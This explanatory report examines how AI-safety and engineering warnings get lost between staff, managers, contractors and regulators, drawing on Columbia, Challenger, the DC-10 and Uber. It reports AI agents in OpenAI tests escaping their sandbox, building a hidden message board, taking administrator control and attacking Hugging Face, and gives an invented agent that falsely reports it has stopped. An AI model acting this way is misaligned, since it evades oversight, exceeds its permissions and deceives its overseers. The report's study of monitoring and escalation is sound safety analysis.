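# How dissent about AI safety moves between companies, boards, regulators and legislators

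## Concerns, receivers and the ways a warning fails

Dissent about AI safety occurs when people who know an AI system well, mostly engineers and researchers, disagree with a decision to train it, release it or keep it running. The power to stop the system usually lies instead with executives, a board of directors, another company that has built the system into its product, a government agency or a legislature. A warning has to reach them, and at each step somebody chooses whether to pass it on and how to word it.

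*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, November 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to describe alarm among staff at two frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models). The alarm reached a news site, but it is harder to find out whether it also reached the people who decide on releases, and in what form.

Engineers faced the same problem long before AI. The best-known cases are the space shuttles Challenger (lost in 1986) and Columbia (2003), the cargo door of the DC-10 airliner, the automatic train control on the San Francisco Bay Area's BART rail system, the Boeing 737 MAX, and the submersible Titan, which imploded in 2023. *Dissenting Opinions*, a NASA safety briefing, acknowledges that people inside and outside the agency held technically sound views that decision-makers never heard.

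### Concern, dissent, incident report, whistleblowing

In an invented case, Ruth tests AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps using software tools, at a frontier developer. In 6 of 200 test runs, an agent she has told to stop reports that it has stopped but keeps working. A hospital-supply firm is about to build the model into its ordering system, which makes the firm a deployer. Ruth writes to her manager that the fault could lead to wrong drug orders. Her message is a concern, a statement by someone with technical knowledge that a system or decision may cause harm. Nobody has decided anything yet, and she isn't accusing anyone.

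A week later the company sets a release date, although the fault is still there. Ruth writes again to argue that the release should wait. This message is dissent, because it opposes a decision the organisation has made or is about to make. If she asks her manager to put it before the head of safety, she is also escalating, which means passing a concern to someone with more authority to act on it.

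NASA defines dissent more narrowly. According to NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs*, a team member who assesses a decision can agree, disagree but fully support it, or disagree and submit a formal dissenting opinion. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires that a formal dissent have a sound rationale, that the objector judge it important enough for higher management to review, and that the objector specifically ask for the process. The National Academies' *Review and Assessment of Planetary Protection Policy Development Processes* (2018) describes such an opinion as a request that senior managers reopen a decision. The high bar is reasonable because they cannot reopen every decision. But an engineer who objects in a meeting and never files the form has also dissented, and that objection is easier to lose.

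The model from Ruth's company goes on sale, a pharmacist cancels an order, and the agent places it anyway. The deployer's support desk files an incident report with the date, the software version and what happened. The report describes an event, so the person who files it needs no opinion about whether the release was wise. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) treats such reporting as a monitoring system whose designers must decide which events count, what information to collect, who must or may report, and who receives the reports. It also notes that compliance can be low even where reporting is mandatory, as with reactions to vaccines. A further weakness in Ruth's case is that the incident report omits the 6 runs in 200, because the support desk has never heard of them.

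Ruth then learns that her company has filed the pharmacy order under user error. She writes to a member of the board, and later to a state agency. She is now a whistleblower, someone who reports wrongdoing or danger outside the normal line of management, whether inside or outside the organisation. Dismissing or demoting her for it would be retaliation. *Organizational dissidence* (Near and Miceli, 1985) gives the standard academic definition, which covers current and former members who disclose illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices "to persons or organizations that may be able to effect action". The law often protects less than this definition covers.

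### Who can receive a concern

A receiver is the person or body to whom someone addresses a concern. Ruth could choose among eight receivers, listed here from nearest to most distant.

| Receiver | What it can do | What it normally knows |
|---|---|---|
| Line manager | Stop or repeat a test, delay the team's own work, pass the concern up | The system in detail, and the schedule that a delay would upset |
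| Safety or incident team | Investigate, ask for more tests, recommend against a release | Test results from several teams |
| Partner company | Switch the model off in its own product, refuse an update, end the contract | How the system behaves in use, but little about how the developer tested it |
| Board of directors | Withhold a release, replace the chief executive | Mostly what executives present to it |
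| Outside evaluator | Test the model, investigate an incident, advise, publish if its contract allows | What the developer lets it see |
| Agency | Investigate, fine, and keep a product off the market where the law gives it that power | What companies must file, and what individuals bring to it |
| Legislature | Pass laws, summon witnesses, demand documents | Hearings, staff research and the press |
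| Public | Refuse to buy, vote, sue, protest | What companies, journalists and whistleblowers publish |

Receivers further from a system know less about it but usually have more power to bind the company against its will. For example, a line manager can read the test logs but often cannot change a release date, while a legislature can outlaw a product that none of its members has seen tested.

The safety team is close to the evidence, but it may only advise. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's commitment to document reports made to the group, along with the group's decision and reasoning, and to let employees ask for a summary of its recommendations.

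Outside evaluators are independent organisations that test a developer's models or investigate its incidents. As Bommasani and colleagues point out, they need the developer's permission as well as access to the model, and many companies' terms of service prohibit safety research. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which concerns evaluators who work inside a developer, proposes that they report findings first to a designated senior employee responsible for safety, then to an independent oversight body if the matter is serious or unresolved, and to a government body in exceptional cases. It cautions that the steps outside the company will be hard to establish while assessments are voluntary and a developer that dislikes the process can decline them.

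The public can hear a warning in full and still have no power to withhold a model. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares on the stock market, the Center for AI Safety led a public statement about the risks the company was taking, which has more than 1,000 signatories. The sale went ahead and raised more than $81 billion, according to the Center's newsletter *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

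### Five outcomes

When a concern fails to change a decision, one of five things has usually happened to it.

- Unsent: someone knew of the hazard and did not report it. Ruth sees the six runs, assumes that another team has them in hand, and writes nothing.
- Downgraded: a receiver reclassified the concern as less serious than its sender meant. Ruth's manager enters the fault in the tracker as a cosmetic logging error, and nobody above him reads her message.
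- Not forwarded: the concern stayed with a receiver who lacked the power to act. The manager believes Ruth, cannot move the release date himself, and leaves her message in his inbox.
- Unusable: the concern reached a body without the authority, expertise or detail to act on it. Ruth is afraid of breaching her confidentiality agreement and leaves the logs out of her letter to the state agency, whose staff cannot tell what to look for.
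- Overruled: the concern arrived intact and the decision-maker decided against it. The chief executive reads the logs, questions Ruth for an hour, and releases the model in the belief that pharmacists will catch any wrong orders.

An overruling loses no information. If somebody handed the decision-maker Ruth's original message after a downgrade, the decision might change. After an overruling it would not, because the chief executive has already read the message. He may be wrong, but he may also be right, since companies routinely ship software with known faults and somebody has to judge which of them matter. A better reporting channel would not have altered his judgement about the risk. Giving the decision to someone else might change the outcome, as might giving the person who makes the decision more to lose from a bad one.

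A real case can fit more than one definition. A manager who could have delayed the release but files the fault as cosmetic has downgraded the concern and in effect ruled on it too. It then matters whether he understood the claim as Ruth meant it before he set it aside. Outcomes can also occur in sequence. If an executive approves the release after seeing only the tracker entry, the executive has not overruled Ruth, because her concern was lost when the manager filed it and never reached the executive intact.

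### What the evidence consists of

To place a real case under one of these outcomes, an investigator has to establish what each person knew and when. In most of the engineering cases, an official inquiry did this. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident interviewed more than 160 people and collected almost 6,300 documents, totaling over 122,000 pages. It began by hearing NASA officials describe their own investigation. In a closed session on 10 February 1986, it found the first sign that Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the shuttle's solid rocket motors, had initially recommended against the launch. Within days the commission had moved from overseeing NASA's investigation to conducting its own, and it went on to interview people from both ends of the conference call in which NASA and Thiokol had argued about whether to launch.

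The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) draws on even more records, an estimated 600,000 pages, along with two dozen official interviews and information from whistleblowers. This material allowed the staff to trace a single test result through the company. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS, the aircraft's automatic flight-control software, activated without a command, and found the result "catastrophic". The staff followed that finding through six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018 and concluded that Boeing had never shared it with the Federal Aviation Administration, the agency that certifies airliners. Democratic staff alone wrote the report, and they complained that the Department of Transportation had been slow to provide records and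 had apparently withheld some.

Many of these bodies could issue subpoenas, which are legal orders to testify or hand over evidence. Congressional committees have that power, and so does the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents. The Coast Guard board on the Titan also had it, though Courthouse News reports that it did not cover large amounts of video held by witnesses who were not US citizens. Much of what that board gathered is now public. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Titan Submersible* page carries interview transcripts and exhibits along with the final report.

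Investigators can also get at the facts without compulsion. NASA's administrator chartered the Columbia board, whose members then had the charter rewritten to secure their own staff, budget and records. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) explains that the board promised witnesses confidentiality and did not take their statements under oath, because it reasoned that people who fear dismissal or prosecution will otherwise keep quiet. Outsiders therefore cannot check the statements. Spaceflight Now's *No 'privileged' testimony or transcripts to be made public* (2003) quotes the chairman, Harold Gehman, promising that the board would corroborate any serious allegation and publish what it corroborated, while the testimony stayed closed.

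For AI, the record consists mostly of companies' own reports, court filings, press reports and personal statements. OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in autumn 2026 is typical. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (Koch, 2026), gives both versions. OpenAI said that the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The researchers replied that they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond the mandates of their jobs. One of them, Mikita Balesni, says he learned that the company no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. Koch, Turner and Scorah help AI whistleblowers and side with the researchers; they add that OpenAI repeated its accusation without offering further evidence. The Challenger commission could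 compare sworn testimony from officials and contractors with their documents, but readers of this case have two incompatible statements. Press reporting has a similar limit. Mills had more than two dozen sources, which is good evidence that a worry is widespread but does not establish which test result went to which executive.

This difference biases any comparison between the two groups. Unsent and downgraded concerns are recorded in internal files, which an inquiry may be able to read but a journalist usually cannot. The press relies on what employees are willing to tell it, and employees who speak to the press often believe that management heard the warning and refused it. AI cases will therefore tend to look like overrulings, even some in which the decision-maker only saw a mild summary. For the same reason, the absence of known downgrades at a frontier developer is weak evidence that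 none occurred. The engineering record is also biased, because inquiries follow disasters, but it is a much better guide to how a warning gets lost as it passes from one person to another. The AI record can establish that a dispute took place and roughly what each side maintains, but any label placed on such a case is provisional until documents come out. Some may come out through the courts, since Hiscott and Hendrycks report new lawsuits against AI companies in November 2026, and litigants can demand internal records if their cases get that far.

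## Raising a concern inside the organisation

Most concerns go first to somebody in the same organisation, such as a manager, a safety team or an on-call engineer. Some of the best-documented losses of safety information happened at this step, even though colleagues have the same employer and can usually look at the same data, which ought to make it the easiest step.

### What a report needs to contain

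People who understand a problem less well than its discoverer will shorten the report, retell it and decide on it. A concern has a better chance of surviving this if it contains five things. Ruth, the invented tester, might write:

- Observation: in 6 of 200 runs, the agent reported that it had stopped and went on working.
- Hazard: in a hospital's ordering system, it could place a drug order that a pharmacist has cancelled.
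- Decision requested: hold the release until the team has found the cause.
- Deadline: Thursday, because the customer installs the model on Friday.
- Person able to decide: the head of safety, who can hold a release.

Ruth should separate what she observed from the hazard she infers. A manager who doubts her inference about hospitals can then still pass on the six runs, and someone else may draw a better conclusion from them. Her report should include a request, because the recipient can agree with all of it and still do nothing if she hasn't asked for anything. If she doesn't give a date, the recipient will put the report behind work that has one. If she writes to a mailing list, each reader can assume that someone else will deal with it.

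### Columbia

On 16 January 2003, 82 seconds after lift-off, a piece of insulating foam broke off the space shuttle Columbia's fuel tank and struck the left wing. Engineers who reviewed the launch film the next day had never seen so large a piece hit a shuttle so late in its ascent. None of their cameras had a clear view of the impact. One was out of focus and another showed only the top of the wing, according to Spaceflight Now's *Decision-making during the flight*, which reproduces part of the accident board's report. The engineers wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit, but it never did. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and all seven astronauts died.

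The Columbia Accident Investigation Board counted three requests for pictures. On 17 January Bob Page, who chaired the group that reviewed the film, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager at Kennedy Space Center. On 21 January Bob White, a manager at the contractor United Space Alliance, telephoned Lambert Austin, a shuttle manager at Johnson Space Center in Houston, because White's engineers wanted images. The same day Rodney Rocha emailed Paul Shack, a manager in Johnson's engineering directorate. Rocha was NASA's co-chair of the Debris Assessment Team, the NASA and contractor engineers working out what the foam had done. His request went through the engineering directorate instead of the chain of command that ran the flight. As a result, the board found, managers saw it as something engineers would like to have but that was not urgent for the flight.

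Hale and Austin approached the Defense Department for pictures. According to the board's reconstruction, Linda Ham, who chaired the Mission Management Team in charge of the flight, heard about this on the morning of 22 January and asked Austin who wanted them. Austin told her about White's call. Ham then asked four other managers whether they had a "requirement" for images, and none did. NASA's liaison officer withdrew the request at 8:30, less than 90 minutes after NASA had made it. Ham never asked the Debris Assessment Team, and she has said publicly that she did not know its members wanted pictures.

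Managers had some grounds for refusing the request for images. According to notes the board obtained, Ham thought the crew could do nothing about damage even if a picture showed it. Turning the shuttle to expose the wing would also have interrupted experiments. Calvin Schomburg, a tile specialist whom the managers trusted, told them to expect minor repairs after landing, but he was not an expert on the carbon panels along the wing's front edge, which the foam might also have hit. Managers thought the military's images would be too coarse to help, although nobody in the flight's chain of command had the security clearance needed to know. No one had checked whether the crew could be helped, either. NASA later studied the question at the board's request and judged that a rescue by the shuttle Atlantis would have been difficult but feasible if managers had learned of the damage early in the flight.

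That afternoon the Debris Assessment Team discussed whether it had a "mandatory need" for images, because a contractor manager had told its other co-chair that this was required. When the board asked members what the phrase meant, most shrugged. Their main tool was Crater, a formula for predicting how deep debris would penetrate the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, and the foam was about 400 times larger than the debris used to calibrate it. Crater predicted a hole deeper than the tile. The engineers discounted this because the formula had overestimated damage in tests with small objects and ignored the dense layer at the bottom of each tile. They could not check that judgement, or show that the damage was serious enough to justify taking images, without the images themselves. The board pointed out that this reversed NASA's usual rule, under which engineers have to show that a flight is safe.

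In his email of 21 January, Rocha had described the uncertainty, warned that the answer might be anything from acceptable to "horrible", and asked for Frank Benz, Johnson's engineering director, to approach the programme's managers. He gave no deadline and did not spell out that the crew might die. After learning of the refusal, he wrote a much stronger message. In it he called the refusal wrong and "bordering on irresponsible", named the parts of the wing where damage would matter most, warned of "potentially grave hazards", and asked to speak to Benz before the Mission Management Team met on Friday. This draft had nearly everything a report needs, but Rocha printed it, showed it to a colleague and did not send it. He told the board that he had not wanted to jump the chain of command.

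Spaceflight Now reports that Rocha's draft email listed 14 recipients and that, according to a handwritten note, its contents were shared in conversation instead. The text reproduced in *Draft email from Rodney Rocha regarding possible damage to Columbia* (Rocha, 2003) concedes that the team might lack a confident answer "even with additional images". The board's version has "without" at that point, which removes the concession. The day after Rocha wrote the draft, a colleague in mission operations offered to seek the images through her own channels. He declined because he thought the same managers would have to approve them.

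On 24 January, so many engineers came to hear the team's findings that some stood in the hallway. The team reported that its analysis showed no threat to the flight, but stressed that the analysis was very uncertain. An hour later Don McCormack, the manager they had briefed, gave the Mission Management Team a spoken summary without the charts. He mentioned "a lot of uncertainty", but Ham's questions were about whether the damage meant anything worse than replacing tiles after landing, and McCormack agreed that it did not. The official minutes did not mention the foam.

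The engineers did not know that the wing was fatally damaged. By 27 January Rocha and several colleagues had accepted the finding that the flight was safe, although most still wanted pictures. They had lost the argument about how much uncertainty was tolerable, largely without getting to make it to Ham. She knew of the general danger, because Austin had told her in writing on 22 January that foam could cause catastrophic damage and had listed the carbon panels among the critical areas. But the team's doubts about this particular strike reached her in weakened form. The image requests and the analysis are best described as downgraded, and Rocha did not send his strongest warning.

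### Why nobody has to hide anything

Diane Vaughan, a sociologist who later worked with the Columbia board, developed two explanations for this kind of loss in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). One, which she called the normalisation of deviance, can happen without anyone breaking a rule. A part behaves in a way its designers did not intend, engineers study the problem and judge it tolerable, and the next flight comes back safely. The engineers now see the problem as normal, and they compare the next, slightly worse instance with it instead of with the original design.

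The shuttle's design requirements originally allowed no debris. In October 2002 foam from the same part of the tank that later shed foam onto Columbia hit one of the boosters, and for the first time the programme declined to classify such a loss as an in-flight anomaly. Before the next launch, managers agreed with little debate that the shuttle could fly safely with the foam problem unsolved. During Columbia's flight Ham reread the argument for that decision and told her boss that it "was lousy then and still is", but she had attended the review that accepted it and had not objected.

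The main criticism of the concept is that it works best in hindsight. Engineers have to accept many anomalies, usually for good reasons, and normalisation looks the same to the people involved whether the anomaly is harmless or fatal. Charles Perrow, another sociologist of accidents, objected that Vaughan's account of Challenger attributed to culture what managers had done by using their power over engineers. Columbia partly supports him. The board found that most of Ham's questions about the foam concerned the next launch, at a time when NASA was struggling to meet a fixed date for the space station.

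Vaughan's other concept, structural secrecy, describes how the ordinary division of work keeps people from knowing what their colleagues know. Specialists use terms that outsiders misread, summaries omit caveats, and each office keeps its own records. McCormack's briefing is an example, because he concealed nothing and still left Ham with a wrong impression. Another example is the work of Robert Daugherty, a landing-gear engineer at another NASA centre, who simulated a landing with two flat tyres. He sent his favourable results to a wide audience but shared the worst ones only with his own management and a few engineers in Houston.

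Every large organisation divides its work, so structural secrecy cannot by itself explain why some managers find out what they need and others do not. The concept can also excuse people too easily. Ham could have telephoned Rocha, and the board put the managers' claim that they had not heard the engineers' concerns partly down to "their not asking or listening".

### What people at OpenAI saw

In July 2026, AI agents undergoing cybersecurity tests at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) lists signs of trouble that go back two months.

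| Date in 2026 | What the agents had done | What people at OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 8 May | One agent tried to reach the internet, failed, and left a file in an internal software store | No recorded observation |
| 12–13 May | Agents began to leave notes for one another in the store, which became a message board | No recorded observation |
| About 26 May | Agents got onto the internet without permission | An internal team saw message-board activity and disallowed internet access |
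| 27 June | Agents probed the internal network | On-call staff traced an automated alert to a cybersecurity test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had taken administrator-level control of the store, which then failed | Responders found the compromise, took the store offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |

OpenAI writes that at the time of the July repairs, the message board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response". But a team had seen activity on it in May, and the responders on 27 June had also identified it. When the tests restarted, those leaders still did not know what others in the company had found.

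Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* fairly sums this up as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI's account records observations that people did not escalate. It mentions no employee who asked for the tests to stop and no executive who refused. The team that made the May observation apparently did not pass it on, since OpenAI mentions no report from them to anyone else. The 27 June alert was downgraded because the staff who investigated it concluded that the test could go on. They also seem not to have told anyone else what they knew about the message board.

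These labels are provisional because the account is the company's own and might leave out an engineer who objected in a chat message. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examined the agents' behaviour but not the conduct of staff. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general has subpoenaed OpenAI in an investigation of the attack, which may reveal internal messages.

There is also an innocent explanation for the decision of 27 June. The test was meant to measure how well a model could find and exploit security flaws, so an agent that probed a network may have seemed to be doing its job. OpenAI also says that cheating by agents is a common problem and usually amounts to finding answers on public websites. Staff who see it every week may well stop seeing a new kind as unusual. If so, Vaughan's idea of normalisation applies here too, though OpenAI has published nothing about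 what the staff were thinking.

### A warning that reached the executives

On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving car division, emailed a warning to the division's head, Eric Meyhofer, and other executives and lawyers. He wrote that the test cars had been damaged nearly every other day in February and that several of the human operators seemed poorly vetted or trained. He wanted Uber to cut the fleet sharply and put a second operator back in each car. Five days later, in Tempe, Arizona, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road, and the car's only operator had been looking at a phone. The Information, a technology news site, revealed Miller's email in December 2018.

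In his email, Miller reported observations, identified a hazard and made specific requests, and he sent it to people who could have taken the cars off the road that day. The cars kept driving, but the public record does not show that the executives had made a decision, so "overruled" is only the closest label. Five days was long enough to pause the testing programme, though short for reorganising it. Better wording would probably not have helped Miller, but a rule that kept the cars parked until somebody answered such an email might have.

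### The differing professional opinion

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, has a formal procedure for employees who think the agency itself has got something wrong. The NRC's directive *Differing Professional Opinion Program* (2023) sets out these steps:

1. The employee discusses the disagreement informally with a supervisor or with the managers responsible for the disputed position. These talks have no time limit, and nobody has to track them or take notes.
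2. If the position is still a draft, the employee can use a separate "non-concurrence" process. Once the agency has adopted the position, the employee can file a differing professional opinion.
3. The employee fills in a form. It asks for the agency's position, the employee's own view, the consequences of ignoring it, and proposed alternatives. The employee also rates the urgency, safety significance and complexity of the issue as high, medium or low.
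4. A programme manager screens the form, normally within ten business days, and may bring the employee and the decision-maker together to look for a quick settlement.
5. If that fails, an office director or regional administrator takes charge of the case and helps to set up a panel of specialists who are independent of the issue. The employee can suggest members.
6. The panel reports its conclusions. The director then decides, gives the employee the reasons, and sets dates for any follow-up.
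7. The employee can appeal to the agency's executive director or, in some cases, to the commissioners. Contractors can file an opinion but cannot appeal.

An employee who doesn't want to be identified can file an opinion through a manager, but the programme does not accept fully anonymous opinions. An employee whose opinion is rejected must still carry out work that follows from the decision, but can still go to the inspector general or to Congress.

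This procedure would have suited Rocha in several ways. Because the agency's own rules provide for the form, an employee who files one is not jumping the chain of command. Somebody has to reply with reasons, so the employee at least learns who refused and why, whereas the Debris Assessment Team never learned that the refusal was partly an answer to other people's requests. The employee also does not have to prove that an accident will happen.

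There is little evidence about how well the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) process for differing professional opinions works. In a 2014 post about its own assessment of the process, the NRC counted 28 opinions filed since 2004 and 24 decisions, but did not state how often the employee had won. It surveyed the 12 filers who still worked there. Nine replied, all of whom said management had heard their views, and seven thought the process had improved the final decision. These results are favourable, but the survey excluded former employees, and people with bad experiences are more likely to leave. Among NRC staff in general, 18 percent worried that using the process could harm their careers, and another 46 percent were unsure. In 2000, the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Review of NRC's Differing Professional View/Differing Professional Opinion Program* found that offices ran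 the process inconsistently and that it was "not viewed as effective". The evidence suggests that filers mostly feel heard, but does not show whether the process makes reactors safer.

The process has also been slow. The NRC's 2023 directive aimed for a decision within 135 business days, more than six months, and the agency did not always meet that target. According to Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026), the target since March 2026 has been 11 to 21 business days. The NRC now ranks each issue with a safety screening tool and frees staff from other work while they review a case. Mike King, the agency's executive director for operations, argues that many disputes have little safety significance and do not deserve years of work. That is reasonable for an agency that makes thousands of decisions a year and sees about ten formal disputes or fewer. The risk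 is that the NRC screens each issue before anyone has studied it closely, so it could mistakenly give a serious concern a low ranking.

Even the new target is too slow for some dangers. Columbia re-entered ten days after Ham's decision, and the Tempe crash came five days after Miller's email. The directive does let senior officials act at once on an opinion that raises an immediate safety problem. A bigger gap for a case like OpenAI's is that the procedure only covers objections to a position the agency has adopted. The team that saw disallowed internet access in May had no such position to oppose. It needed a quick way to report something odd to someone who could judge whether it mattered.

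### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's changes mostly target that earlier stage. The company has expanded automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning and its actions during training and testing. It wants these monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. The most serious alerts page someone, at any hour, who can end the experiment. If the teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* describes this pause as automatic, but in OpenAI's own description, people still have to order it, and the company was building a system to stop tests when nobody answers a page.

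Under the 30-minute rule, staff no longer need to show that an agent is dangerous before they stop it. Doubt about its safety is enough, which puts the burden of proof where the Columbia board thought it belonged. Such a rule would have required the on-call staff of 27 June to pause the test unless they could show that the alert was false. However, false alarms will interrupt research, and staff who deal with many of them will be tempted to clear alerts quickly.

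OpenAI is also adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour (an AI acting against its developers' intentions) to its incident response plan. The protocol is meant to set out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must take part, and who may pause a test, isolate a system or approve a restart. Much of this was still a plan when OpenAI published its report in August 2026.

OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. One team had seen the agents online around 26 May, more than six weeks before the breach. The protocol is supposed to cover what employees notice as well as what monitors flag, but OpenAI gives far less detail about how an employee's observation would reach someone with the power to stop a test.

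## From a contractor's engineers to the customer: the DC-10 and Challenger

Rodney Rocha and Linda Ham both worked for NASA. When an engineer works for a contractor and the contractor's customer makes the decision, the contract between the two companies also affects the consequences of giving a warning, who may deliver it and how the customer understands it.

A contractor that reports a hazard in its own design may be admitting fault, and the party at fault usually pays for the repair. The customer could therefore use an engineer's written warning to argue that the contractor should pay, and the contractor's managers know this when they decide whether to pass the warning on.

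Contracts also limit who speaks for each side. Lawrence Mulloy managed the space shuttle's booster rockets at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center. He told the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident that he took his recommendations from Joe Kilminster, who ran the booster programme at the contractor, Morton Thiokol. The arrangement is sensible, because a customer that acted on any engineer's remarks would soon have contradictory instructions. But it also means that an engineer's objection carries official weight only if the manager who speaks for the contractor adopts it.

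The customer usually also wants the contractor's approval in writing. Before each shuttle flight, contractors certified that their parts were ready. This signature establishes who is responsible if the part fails, but a busy customer can easily mistake it for evidence that the part is safe.

### The DC-10 cargo door

McDonnell Douglas, which made the DC-10 airliner, hired Convair, a division of General Dynamics, to design and build the fuselage and its doors. The rear cargo door opened outwards, so in flight the air pressure inside pushed against its latches. After an electric motor closed the latches, a baggage handler pulled down a handle on the outside, which moved lock pins into place and shut a small vent door. The handle was supposed to jam if the latches had not closed fully. But a handler could force it down, and the door then looked locked when it was not.

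If the cargo door came off in flight, the hold would lose pressure at once while the cabin above stayed pressurised. The vents between them were too small to equalise the pressure, so the cabin floor would collapse onto the cables that controlled the tail.

Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* reports that inspectors from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) knew that a cargo door had blown off during certification tests in 1970. On 12 June 1972, another blew off an American Airlines flight at 11,750 feet near Windsor, Ontario. Part of the floor collapsed and damaged the control cables, but the crew steered with the engines and landed. All 67 people on board survived.

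Fifteen days later, on 27 June, Convair's director of product engineering, Dan Applegate, wrote a memo to his superior, J. B. Hurt, who managed Convair's support for the DC-10. MiGFlug's *Turkish Airlines 981*, an article on a commercial aviation site, quotes his prediction that cargo doors would come open within the next 20 years, and that this would "usually result in the loss of the airplane". According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster*, Applegate also wrote that successive changes had made the door less safe, and he feared that McDonnell Douglas was preparing to blame Convair for any accident. McDonnell Douglas was working on the latches, but Applegate expected doors to open for other reasons too, so he wanted Convair's top managers to persuade McDonnell Douglas to fix the floor.

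The journalists Paul Eddy, Elaine Potter and Bruce Page published Hurt's reply in their book *Destination Disaster* (1976). Hurt did not dispute the facts. But the contract obliged Convair to object to any design approach it thought unsafe, and Convair had not objected to the floor when McDonnell Douglas first proposed it. Hurt expected McDonnell Douglas to treat a late objection as an admission that Convair had been wrong from the start and owed the cost of the corrections. The companies were already negotiating over a design change and who was responsible for it. Hurt called this "an interesting legal and moral problem". He advised Convair to raise the subject only if it was prepared to pay all or much of the bill.

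The clause was presumably meant to make a subcontractor speak up early. After Convair missed its chance to do so, the clause gave it a reason to keep quiet. Its senior managers decided not to approach McDonnell Douglas, on the grounds that McDonnell Douglas already knew everything Applegate had written. In this report's terms, they did not forward the concern. Hurt and his superiors understood it and apparently believed it, but Convair could not change the DC-10 on its own.

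The managers had a point that others already knew of the hazards. McDonnell Douglas had considered vents in the floor and rejected them. On 6 July 1972, nine days after Applegate wrote his memo, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sent *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) to John Shaffer, the head of the FAA. The board recommended a handle that would not close unless the lock pins were engaged, and protection for the floor if a hold lost pressure. The official who could order both changes therefore knew of both hazards without hearing from Convair. Applegate's memo would have added a judgement from the fuselage's own designers that another failure was inevitable. That might have been harder to set aside, but nobody can show that it would have changed the decision.

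According to the FAA's own account, its staff wrote an airworthiness directive, an order that airlines must obey, but did not release it. McDonnell Douglas proposed sending the airlines service bulletins, which are a manufacturer's instructions, and the FAA agreed without making them compulsory. MiGFlug describes this as a gentlemen's agreement between Shaffer and Jackson McGowen, the head of McDonnell Douglas's aircraft division. McDonnell Douglas had a commercial reason to avoid a directive, because it was competing with Boeing and Lockheed in a market that many people thought too small for three wide-body airliners. The FAA, like most regulators, depended heavily on the manufacturer for its knowledge of the aircraft.

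On 3 March 1974, 614 days after Applegate wrote his memo, a Turkish Airlines DC-10 left Paris for London. About ten minutes after take-off the rear cargo door came off and the floor gave way. Six passengers fell out with their seats, and the crew lost control. The aircraft crashed into a forest 77 seconds later and killed all 346 people on board.

One of the bulletins called for a support plate that would stop a handler from forcing the door handle. McDonnell Douglas's records listed the plate as installed on this aircraft, but investigators found it missing. The man who closed the door in Paris had noticed nothing unusual. The French commission of inquiry criticised the reliance on voluntary bulletins and recommended compulsory directives wherever safety was at serious risk, whatever they cost. The FAA had already made the 1972 bulletins compulsory through a directive of 6 March, three days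 after the crash, according to a letter from the NTSB (1974).

A directive in 1972 might have led to an inspection that found the missing plate, but an inspector who checked only the paperwork would have seen the work recorded as complete. Applegate had wanted McDonnell Douglas to correct the inadequate venting, and better vents would have improved the crew's chances even with a badly closed door.

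### Thiokol's warnings in 1985

Morton Thiokol built the shuttle's boosters in segments. Two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, kept hot gas from escaping at each joint. Pressure at ignition forced the joints slightly open, and the rings had to spring outwards fast enough to keep the gap sealed. Cold makes rubber stiffer and slower to spring back.

In January 1985 a shuttle flew after unusually cold weather in Florida, and hot gas got past the primary rings in two of these joints. Engineers calculated that the rings had been at 53°F (12°C), the coldest of any flight up to then. Thiokol then squeezed an O-ring between metal plates and pulled the plates apart to imitate the opening of a joint. In a booster, sealing takes less than a second. In the test, the ring kept contact with the metal at 100°F but lost it for 2.4 seconds at 75°F. At 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes,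 when the engineers stopped the test.

In June, engineers who took apart a booster from an April flight found that the primary ring in a nozzle joint had never sealed and that gas had begun to erode the backup ring. Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, wrote two memos in July. According to the commission's summary, he predicted in the first, on the 22nd, that NASA might give the contract to a competitor, or that a flight might fail, unless Thiokol found a solution in time. He addressed the second, on the 31st, to Robert Lund, the vice-president of engineering.

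The Online Ethics Center's *Supporting Materials* reproduces the second memo. Boisjoly wrote that if the nozzle failure were repeated in a joint between segments, it would be a "jump ball" whether the joint held, and the result could be "loss of human life". He asked for an official, full-time team to solve the problem. His manager countersigned the memo, and copies went to four people. The Online Ethics Center places one of them, Boyd Brinton, at NASA, but the commission lists him as a Thiokol manager, so it seems no copy went to the customer. Boisjoly did not mention cold in this memo or ask NASA to stop flying.

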